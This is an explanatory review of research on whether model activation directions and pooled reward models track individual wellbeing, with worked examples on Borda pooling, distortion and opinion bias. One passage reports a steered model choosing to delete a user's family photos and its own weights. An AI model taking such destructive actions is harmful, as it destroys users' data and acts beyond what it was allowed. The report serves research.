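The axis measures the model's own stance. "Joseph is lonely" is a true statement about a bad situation, so its reading would probably be high if the prompt asks whether the statement is true and low if the prompt asks whether the situation is good, even though Joseph's life is the same in both cases. The axis may even measure little more than a tendency to answer yes. Steering changed the model's choices between words such as "positive" and "negative" but not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". This doesn't rule out a tendency to answer yes, because "positive" and "correct" are also words of agreement.

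Other results suggest that a single scale leaves a lot out. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) describes a direction built from short emotional stories in 14 models. In one, Qwen3-4B, a classifier scored a random positive text above a random negative one 90.9% of the time, and 90.7% of the time after the researchers removed the direction and retrained the classifier. Almost all the information about sentiment was therefore available elsewhere in the activations.

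Models also conflate different kinds of good in ways that a scale of pleasantness wouldn't predict. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of grammaticality correlated more strongly with its ratings of morality (0.48) than with its ratings of valence (0.21). These are ratings, not activations, but they give a reason to check what else a "good" direction responds to. For example, Ruth's score for moving into care shouldn't rise because the model rates sparing her children worry as considerate.

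### Harm to the model and harm to the user

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) presents evidence for a separate direction for harm to oneself. The researchers wrote 200 sentences. Half were about pain, including injury, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. The other half described fear, anger, bad news, harmless bodily sensations or nothing in particular. In 25 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation for the second half from the average for the first, then removed the main patterns of variation among the painless sentences.

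The experiment used 420 short conversations written to test whose pain the direction followed. In 220 of them the user mistreated the model, for instance by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work. In 100 the user was suffering, and the other 100 were ordinary exchanges. Each conversation's score came from the activations just before the model's reply. The scores were rescaled so that zero was the average across all conversations and 1 was one standard deviation above it.

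| | Pain direction | Fear direction | Negative-emotion direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Ordinary conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

In all 25 models, harm to the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. Conversations with users in physical pain, such as from a broken arm, scored lowest of all 21 types (−1.43). If Joseph told the model that he had broken his hip, the pain score would probably be lower than if he had asked for a recipe. The directions for fear and negative emotion did respond to users' distress, which may be why a user in crisis lowers the scores in *AI Wellbeing* without raising the pain score.

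The wording of the conversations could have produced some of this, because mistreatment was addressed to "you" while suffering users wrote about "I". Tagliabue and colleagues tested kind sentences addressed to the model, which scored −0.03. That is 0.32 above ordinary conversation, whereas mistreatment scored 0.78 above it, so being addressed directly may explain up to two-fifths of the rise for mistreatment. They also rewrote the insults in the first person, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The score for angry and insulting conversations fell from +0.58 to +0.12, although most of the words were the same.

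They repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The vectors separated sentences about pain from the others fairly well, but they didn't reproduce the difference between harm to the model and harm to the user. That difference was 1.03 in the language models and ranged from −0.44 to +0.30 in the four sets of word vectors.

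But the "self" that the direction tracks in these results may be whoever speaks next, rather than the model. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke every line and the user was about to reply, mistreatment still scored +0.46 and the other speaker's suffering −0.52. They then gave the next speaker one of nine identities, including a nurse, Marie Curie and a talking teapot, and mistreatment scored between +0.57 and +0.60 for all nine.

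The masochist, one of the nine characters, scored +0.58, almost the same as the nurse. A measure of what is bad for a particular person should take some account of that person's tastes. The similar scores are only weak evidence that this direction doesn't, because Tagliabue and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had really taken on the characters, and a masochist might still dislike being called an idiot.

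The separation between pain and other bad states also depends on how the researchers build the directions. Their method subtracts sentences about fear and anger, which pushes the pain direction away from both. The pain direction's cosine similarity with the negative-emotion direction was 0.21 with this method, but 0.77 when they built both directions by comparing with neutral sentences. The models therefore seem to have a large shared component for bad things in general, plus a remainder that distinguishes harm to the next speaker from harm to someone else.

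Adding the pain direction to the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B had a large effect on the model's choices, but those choices don't reveal a consistent preference. It would therefore be wrong to treat the direction as a utility direction with its sign reversed. When offered pairs of buttons, the steered model chose to delete the user's family photos and poems instead of their spam folder 94% of the time, compared with 0% without steering. It also chose to delete its own weights instead of flipping a switch connected to nothing in 75% of trials. Yet it pressed a harmless button that "relieves your pain" less often than the unsteered model did (56% against 86%). When asked which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful button as both on 52% of prompts.

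### Whose emotions the activations represent

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps different people's feelings apart. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters feeling that emotion. They then found a direction for each emotion by averaging the activations for its stories and subtracting the average for all the emotions. These directions differed mainly along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, positions on this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people found them.

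These directions came from stories about fictional characters, but they also predicted what Claude itself preferred. The researchers had it choose between 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Claude's preference for an activity correlated with how strongly it activated the "blissful" direction (0.71) and the "hostile" direction (−0.74). Adding the blissful direction while Claude read about an activity made it choose that activity more often. So a direction built from descriptions of other people's feelings can also work as a rough utility direction for the model, as we'd expect if those feelings and the model's preferences share a general scale.

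The researchers then generated dialogues between a human and an AI in which each speaker had a separately chosen emotion. For each emotion, they built one direction for the current speaker and another for the other speaker, and the two directions were nearly at right angles. But the current speaker's direction was much the same whether the human or the AI was talking, and relabeling them "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. Claude therefore had separate representations for the current speaker and the other speaker, but not for the user and itself. Joseph's sadness would show up along one direction while he is typing and along another once Claude starts to reply.

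Claude also linked emotions to particular people within a text. The researchers wrote 16 examples that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned each person again. In the later layers, each person's emotion became active again when the text returned to that person, while the other person's stayed low. This is the clearest case of one direction whose reading depends on whom the text is about. However, the test was small, and the text named both emotions outright, so Claude didn't have to infer how either person felt from the facts of their life.

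A reading of this kind appears when the text makes it relevant and then fades. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe to track a character's emotional state throughout a dialogue, even when the character hid it. The probe did well above chance on dialogues similar to its training data. But in ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest contained little recognisable emotion, so the researchers doubted that it had found a lasting emotional state.

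In another example, the "terrified" direction tracked a user's interests more closely than their mood. The user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams made the direction more active in later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The difference was especially clear just before Claude's reply, so the direction may have reflected the worried answer Claude was about to give as well as the danger to the user.

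Word associations could account for much of the evidence from stories. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that used only averages of static word vectors to identify which of twelve emotions a story conveyed. Accuracy was 41–51%, compared with about 8% for a uniform guess, even though the writers of the stories weren't allowed to name the emotion. Word associations are a less convincing explanation for the Tylenol example, where only one digit changed.

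### A bad visit counts against the place

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) directly tested whether a good or bad state belongs to the person who has it. Berg and Kaiser built a valence direction from first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. A model then processed a conversation about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They added or subtracted the direction only while the model processed the visits to one zone, then asked the model where it would like to continue. The words were identical in every condition, so only the stored results of the model's earlier computations could carry the effect to its choice. In five of seven open models, adding the direction made the model favour that zone, and subtracting it made the model favour the other.

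In another version, the visitor was Maya. Steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios between the two effects of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. Steering also changed the model's prediction of which zone a third person, Sam, would choose, though Sam had visited neither. When Maya and the model both visited the zones in the same conversation, the choice predicted for each depended somewhat more on that visitor's own experiences. Even so, Berg and Kaiser conclude that the induced state mainly becomes a value of the place.

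If Ruth described a miserable fortnight in a care home, a model that worked this way would also expect Joseph to dislike it there. That would be sensible if Ruth was miserable because the food was cold, but not if it was because she missed her garden. The experiment gave the model no reason to think that Maya, Sam and the model had different tastes, so it was reasonable to assume by default that a bad visit reflected the place rather than the visitor. Nobody has yet tested whether describing someone's tastes would change that assumption.

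### Directions fitted to people's judgments

All these directions come from a model's answers or from texts about emotions, but an older approach uses people's judgments of how pleasant an experience would be. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has a "utilitarianism" section where people ranked everyday scenarios from more to less pleasant. In 2023, researchers used these rankings to find directions inside Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model. They asked the model to consider the amount of happiness in each scenario, and their best probe ordered about 83% of test pairs correctly. Subtracting the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love" gave a direction that ordered about 78% correctly, so a general good-versus-bad direction was enough for most pairs.

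These labels are relevant because they are about how an experience would feel to the person having it, but they don't preserve differences between people. The labellers were workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers told them to rank the scenarios as "a typical person from the US" would, so a worker who would hate a big birthday party was supposed to put that aside. Seven workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded sets without majority agreement. They ran a check with people in India, but only for the section on commonsense morality.

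Suppose one set had contained staying at home, moving into care, and staying at home with a night-time carer. If four of the seven workers had given the same order, that order would have become the correct answer, and the other three workers' rankings would have been discarded. If the workers had split three, two and two, the whole set would have been discarded. The scenarios that people disagree about most are therefore the most likely to be removed, even though they would show whether a probe can tell Ruth from Joseph.

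Before anyone fits a probe, the values that would differ between people, u(home, Ruth) and u(home, Joseph), have already become a single value, u(home). Even if the model's activations combine Joseph's loneliness with the prospect of company, nothing in the training data would lead the probe to use that combination as Joseph would. If the majority put home first, a probe that put care first for Joseph would count as wrong. High accuracy on the remaining pairs shows that the probe matches a majority view of a typical American, on questions where such a view exists.

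None of these directions can yet be read as a particular person's wellbeing. The emotion directions in Claude come closest, because their readings can follow a named person through a text, but they track a feeling that the text makes relevant at that moment. The preference vector of Gilg and colleagues adapts to a persona, but it predicts the choices the model makes in that role. To test whether any direction measures Joseph's wellbeing, researchers would need his own ratings of how things had turned out for him. They would then check whether the readings match his ratings in cases where the model's preference, Ruth's ratings and the typical person's ranking all disagree with his.

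## What does one axis learn when many people's choices are pooled?

A pooled axis mainly learns how often people choose each option over the others. It averages people's rankings, so although people often call the result a "population average", it can put two options in the opposite order from their average utility.

A pooled axis is a single direction or score that researchers fit to many people's choices without recording who made them. The most common example is a reward model. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the ETHICS dataset, a majority vote removed disagreements from the pleasantness rankings before anyone fitted a probe. The training data for a reward model can keep disagreements between people, so it would count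 Joseph's choice of the care home, but without identifying it as his.

### Fitting one score to mixed choices

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It gives each option x a score r(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(x ≻ y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic curve has nearly the same shape as the bell-curve formula in Thurstone's model, so the problems below also affect utilities fitted with Thurstone's model. On the logistic curve, a utility gap of 0 gives a choice probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Increasing the gap from 2 to 4 therefore adds only ten percentage points.

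Suppose 60% of people favour option A by 2 and the other 40% favour option B by 4. Average utility favours B, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. A's supporters choose A 88.1% of the time and B's supporters choose it 1.8% of the time, so the pooled choice rate for A is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

To reproduce this 53.6%, a single pair of scores must differ by ln(0.536 / 0.464), or about 0.14, in favour of A. More data wouldn't change this gap, because the calculation already uses the exact choice rates.

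The fit gives a group less weight as its preference gets stronger, so no fixed set of weights can describe it. The fitted gap of 0.14 matches a weighted average in which B's supporters have a weight of 31%, although they make up 40% of the population. If their preference doubles to 8, average utility favours B by 2.0, but the fitted score still favours A by 0.11, which implies a weight of only 19% for B's supporters.

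The fitted score matches average utility much more closely when people's preferences are weak. If everyone's preferences were a tenth as strong, average utility would favour B by 0.04 and the fitted score would favour B by 0.038. The logistic curve is almost straight near the middle, so "population average" is an accurate description of the score there.

### An average of rankings

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what the pooled fit does with more than two options. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, such as who is choosing. If data is unlimited, every pair is equally likely to be asked about, and the model can give each option any score, then the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of being chosen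 over another option on the list. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place in each voter's ranking.

The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. (A small correction applies if the fit also penalises large scores.) Suppose x wins more often than y but doesn't get a higher score. The Bradley-Terry formula would then predict no more wins for x than for y, which contradicts the data. So the option with more wins must have the higher score.

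Imagine that 100 people in Ruth and Joseph's town rank three options, and always choose the one they prefer:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | Staying at home | Moving into care | Moving in with family |
| 40 people | Moving into care | Moving in with family | Staying at home |

A pooled ranking of two outcomes can depend on which other outcomes the researchers included. Home wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. Care wins only 40% against home but 100% against family, so it averages 70% to home's 60%. The pooled axis puts care first, although most people prefer home to care. If the researchers drop family from the list, home comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about home or care.

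It also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 people pretended to like care least, its average would fall to 40% and home would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is the average, across people, of its percentile in each person's own utilities. A pooled axis is a population average in this sense. Percentiles compress extreme values. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Leaving the grant out is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need it, yet leaving it out gets the higher pooled score. Compression can also be useful, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

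The pooled ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because low-income students depart from the average far more on that option than on others. No algorithm can always recover the average-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons alone. If people always choose what they prefer, a slight preference and an overwhelming one produce the same data.

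*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links this averaging to chatbots that feel like "the safe average". The link is plausible but hard to test, because the Borda result describes an ideal limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models learn from few comparisons and must generalise to new prompts, which makes it hard to tell which rule they follow.

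We can detect when a score hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a mean and a spread to each response in a dataset where raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Differences between the responses' means accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. If "moving into care" had a wide spread, we would likewise suspect that people disagree about it, but we wouldn't know which side Joseph is on.

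### When the score has to be linear

A utility direction can't give every option any score it likes, because each score has to be a weighted sum of the activations. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied pooled fits with this restriction. In their model, each option is a list of features, each person ranks the options by a private set of weights, and the pooled ranking must also come from one set of weights. They tested two requirements:

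- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, the pooled ranking puts x above y.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one set of weights can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the pooled ranking is that one.

Bradley-Terry fitting with linear scores can violate both, even when it is given everyone's complete ranking. We can restate the proof's counterexample with care homes. Ashfield scores 2 for company and 1 for comfort, Birchwood scores 1 and 1, and Cedars scores 0 and 0. Sixty per cent of people weight company at 1 and comfort at 3, so they rank Ashfield first and Cedars last. The other 40% weight company at −1 and ignore comfort, which gives the reverse order. The best pooled fit puts a weight of about 0.27 on company and none on comfort, so the gap in score between Ashfield and Birchwood equals the gap between Birchwood and Cedars.

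Suppose we add a near copy of each home. Each copy has 0.01 less company than the original, and the copy of Cedars also has 0.005 more comfort. The 60% prefer the copy of Cedars to the original because it is more comfortable, and the 40% prefer it because it is quieter. But the pooled weights barely change, so the copy loses points for company and gains almost none for comfort. The pooled axis therefore ranks it below the original, even though everyone prefers the copy.

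Without the linear restriction, the Borda ranking would never do this. It is unclear how often this happens with real probes. An activation has thousands of numbers, so a probe fitted to a few hundred outcomes may be able to give them almost any scores. The restriction matters more for new outcomes, which are the ones we would want a probe to score.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the options that a linear score can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that produces fewer violations than linear Bradley-Terry fitting on both real and synthetic data. These methods make the pooled ranking follow majorities more closely,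 so they don't help Joseph if he is in the minority.

### What a shared reward costs a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present what they call an impossibility result for serving diverse groups with one reward. They assume that each group has its own linear reward, and that a single set of weights can reproduce the choice rates of the whole population. The distance between those pooled weights and a group's own weights is then at least

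ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. The proof relies on the fact that similar weights give similar choice probabilities. If a group's choices differ from the population's, its weights must differ too. They derive a similar lower limit on how far a chatbot trained on the pooled reward falls short of the best chatbot for that group.

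"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. It quantifies the problem we began with, that one fixed score can't suit both Ruth and Joseph, and the number is largest for small groups with unusual preferences. The result doesn't apply to a score that takes the person as an input.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a reward model on choices by two groups with different preferences, simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices and 66.8% of the other's. When the first group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy on its choices fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it was 42.0%, worse than guessing. Accuracy on the majority's choices rose to 71.6%. Real groups are probably less uniform than simulated ones, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

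Their remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group and train the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In a test on the same two groups, GPT-4 judged this chatbot better for the minority than the original 60% of the time. The figure was 45% for a chatbot trained on a single reward learned from both groups' pooled choices, with the majority outnumbering the minority ten to one. Everyone still gets the same chatbot under this remedy, whereas other methods combine a few shared scores differently for each person.

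### How bad the pooled choice can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average utility can be lost by pooling people's choices. It describes a pooled reward as the utility function of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. Distortion is the average utility of the best available option divided by that of the option the method picks, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no average utility is lost.

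They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with utility gaps multiplied by a number β. A higher β means less random choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people. If people choose their best option over their worst 99% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

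The proof describes a population whose pooled choices split about evenly between any two options. Suppose about 19% of people value a specialist dementia service at 1 and every other service at 0, while the remaining 81% value the specialist service at 0 and every other service at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the minority chooses the specialist service over any other 99% of the time and the majority does so 39% of the time, which comes to about 50% overall. Choices between any two of the other services also split evenly, because each person values those services equally. The specialist service has more than twice the average utility of any other (0.19 against 0.08), but the pooled choices don't distinguish it from the rest.

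The Borda rule, and so the pooled Bradley-Terry score, has a worse guarantee. Gölz and colleagues proved that, for the same β, its worst-case distortion is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a tighter upper bound of 4.7 for a model in which people give full rankings. The distortion for a typical population could be much closer to 1.

The guarantee for Borda no longer holds when developers keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do in RLHF. Distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve one popular response, so the fit is poor for two others that people rarely compare with each other. If the chatbot can rarely give the popular response, it has to give one of those two, and it gives the wrong one. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks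 for a mix of responses that no other allowed mix beats on average. It keeps the 2.34 guarantee in this setting too.

Collecting more information from each person may help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how often each person must repeat a comparison before researchers can recover the ranking by average utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to decide, assuming that they choose faster when the difference matters more to them. Both aim to estimate the average more accurately, but even an accurate average could still be wrong for Joseph.

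### Comparing one person's utility with another's

All these averages count a utility gap of 4 for one person as twice a gap of 2 for another. People's choices can't establish this, because each person's utilities have no natural zero or unit. The missing zero doesn't matter when the population is fixed, since adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every option's total equally. The missing unit does matter, because rescaling some people's utilities can change which option has the higher average. If we halve the utilities of B's supporters in the opening example, they favour B by 2 instead of 4, and A's average utility is 0.4 higher than B's.

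The Bradley-Terry model gives everyone the same unit, but that unit measures how consistently a person chooses, not how much the choice matters to them. A gap of 4 means that a person would choose the higher-utility option about 98% of the time. Joseph might choose tea over coffee that reliably but hesitate for months over a care home, even though the care home matters far more to him.

Adding utilities therefore requires a rule for comparing one person's gains with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* discusses one such rule, which compares people by how close they come to their most and least preferred outcomes. Under this rule, someone satisfied by a cheap diet is no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it, and it isn't obvious that this is fair. Fitting one axis to pooled choices replaces the comparison with a count of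 choices, which is also a rule about whose preferences matter and how much.

### Harsanyi's case for one social utility function

The best argument for a single social utility function is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns a fixed group of people and lotteries over outcomes, such as a 90% chance of a safe year at home and a 10% chance of a bad fall. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, the theorem has three assumptions:

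- Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, of what is better all things considered, does too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Expected utility theory requires, among other things, that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which of them is better. Mongin (1994) gives the conclusion in compact form:

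u(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + b

The overall utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, plus a constant. The third assumption implies that two lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so overall utility can depend only on individual utilities. Under expected utility theory, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The function that turns individual utilities into overall utility must preserve all such averages, so it has to be linear.

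The theorem doesn't give us the weights. If we double Joseph's utility scale and halve his weight, the ranking stays the same, so we still need a way to compare his utility with Ruth's.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise the main objection, which is that utilities derived from choices between lotteries reflect how people feel about risk and might not measure how well their lives go. If Ruth is very cautious, her utilities may rise only slightly from a good outcome to a superb one, even if the superb one is much better for her. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one and the dispute is mostly about words. This is a reasonable defence of measuring one person's well-being this way, but Greaves sets aside comparisons between people.

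The assumption about unanimity is also questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two people who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates their own chance of winning, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

Even if we accept the theorem, it doesn't support a single score for "staying at home". Harsanyi's outcomes specify everything that matters to anyone's wellbeing. "Ruth stays at home and Joseph moves into care" is one such outcome, and a social utility function can rank it first. A pooled axis gives "staying at home" one score regardless of who stays, so it can't represent that arrangement.

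### When pooling matters most

Pooling does little harm when people want the same thing. If everyone prefers x to y, x beats any third option at least as often as y does, so x has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) splits each user's utility into a personal part and a shared penalty for unsafe behaviour, and proves that a pooled reward keeps the true order on pairs where users' preferences are consistent. Almost everyone wants a care home without fire hazards, and a pooled score would probably learn that. However, a linear score can still contradict a unanimous preference, as in the Cedars example.

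A group also has to pool its members' preferences somehow when it must make one decision. If the town can afford a hospital bus or a day centre but not both, Ruth and Joseph will get the same one whatever they each want. Either may still object to the rule that combines their preferences, particularly if they belong to a minority with a lot at stake, like the students who need the Pell Grant or the people who need the dementia service.

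Pooling is much harder to justify when each person could have what they want. Suppose people can choose separately between options A and B from the opening example, and each gets a utility of 0 from the option they like less. Giving everyone A, which the pooled score favors, produces an average utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Giving everyone B, which a perfect measure of average utility would rank first, produces 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Giving each person the option they prefer produces 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. Correcting the pooled score would therefore gain 0.4, and letting people choose for themselves would gain another 1.2. These figures depend on how we compare different people's utilities, but the case for separate choices doesn't, because nobody does worse than under either uniform policy and some people do better.

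## Whose opinions do models' preferences resemble?

The answer depends on the model and on how researchers ask, but some patterns recur. Chatbots trained on human feedback have tended to answer like liberal, well-educated Americans, and models that judge chatbot responses tend to prefer secular replies to religious ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from models' answers and scores, and very little from directions in their activations.

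### Comparing a model with a survey

Researchers usually give a model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of different groups of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to compare nine models with 60 groups in the United States.

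A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so each question gives two distributions, one for the model and one for the group. The researchers measured how far they would have to move the model's probabilities along the scale of answers to reproduce the group's:

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The similarity between a model and a group on one question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the average number of steps the model's answers must move to match the group's and N is the number of possible answers. The overall similarity is the average over all the questions. Suppose a question about how much people worry about living alone has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 60% of a group choose the first, 30% the second and 10% the third. A model that always gives the second answer is 0.7 steps away, so its similarity is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77. A model that always gives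 the fourth answer is 2.5 steps away, so its similarity is about 0.17.

Models that had only learned to predict internet text were closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. Two versions of GPT-3 illustrate the difference:

| Similarity to | davinci (text only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
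|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The version with human feedback was closer to richer people than to poorer ones, but it resembled all four groups less than the older version did. One reason is that it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even where the members of a group disagree. For instance, it gave over 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, though no real group of liberals approves of him that uniformly. It had learned the most common liberal opinion, so it represented liberals as a group poorly. On religion, it was closer to conservatives.

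Each of the 60 groups was more similar to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. All the models were a poor match for people over 65 and for widowed people, and Joseph belongs to both groups. Santurkar and colleagues point out that hardly anyone over 65 had worked as a rater in OpenAI's published research on human feedback. But the models trained only on text, without raters, also matched older people poorly, so the text probably contributes to the problem.

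### Models that score responses

Those chatbots are now several generations old, and later studies have examined the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 of the Pew questions, had them score every answer, and converted the scores into probabilities. The overall match with people's opinions depended mostly on which model was tested. The ranking of groups by how closely they matched was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern for OpenAI's chatbots.

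The result for education is less certain than the one for income. The order of the income groups was similar across the seven models (0.91), but the order of the education groups varied much more (0.42). The method may also favour groups whose members disagree with one another. A reward model whose scores barely differ gives every answer almost the same probability, so it would appear most similar to the group whose answers are most spread out, even if none of its preferences matched that group's views.

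The lean is clearer on religion. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built on the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries. Ten of the survey's questions place people on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, obedience and national pride, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put more weight on tolerance and quality of life.

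GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to real questions people had asked chatbots, with one reply leaning towards each end of a scale. Four chatbots acting as judges and two trained reward models then chose between the replies. When given no information about the user, all six tended to favour replies that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Overall, they leaned strongly towards secular values and moderately towards self-expression.

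The models clearly lean towards views held by a minority of the people surveyed. About 54% of the roughly 94,000 respondents were on the traditional side of the first scale, and 58% were on the survival side of the second. Only 29% combined secular values with self-expression. These percentages are not shares of humanity, because the survey doesn't sample countries in proportion to their populations. Some of the models' lean could come from the test itself, because one model wrote all the replies and may write better secular replies than religious ones.

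### The same choices, different values

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of that model's leanings survive the training on people's choices. We therefore can't work out a reward model's leanings just by finding out who made those choices.

The researchers studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had the models score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had already sorted 263 of the words into "agency" words, such as "freedom" and "success", which are about individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", which are about relationships. Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words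 higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. In 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favored communion words over agency words, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3. Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, still gave different top answers, which were variations of "Love" for the one built on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Llama.

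Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave these words before being trained as reward models. They also trained reward models from both, using identical data and settings, and report that the difference was "surprisingly durable". A reward model's scores therefore depend on the model it started from as well as on the people whose choices trained it.

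This could matter to Ruth, who wants to keep her independence, and to Joseph, who wants company. Of two reward models trained on the same people's choices, one might therefore favour Ruth and the other Joseph. However, one-word answers are very different from decisions about care, and no one has tested whether the models would also differ in those decisions.

### Political values and larger models

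On politics, models resemble one another more than they resemble American politicians as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 proposals for US policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and fitted utilities to models' choices between them. They also fitted utilities for more than 30 politicians and party averages, using Llama 3.3 70B to simulate each one's choices. In a principal component analysis of the utilities, the first component separated left from right and accounted for 72.7% of the variation, while the second accounted for only 7.6%. Most of the models clustered on the left.

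Llama simulated the politicians on this map. If it exaggerates the differences between the parties, the main component will look more partisan than American politics is, and the models will look closer together by comparison. The map supports the claim that the models rank policies similarly, and that their ranking is closer to that of a simulated Democrat, but it can't show how close they are to real voters.

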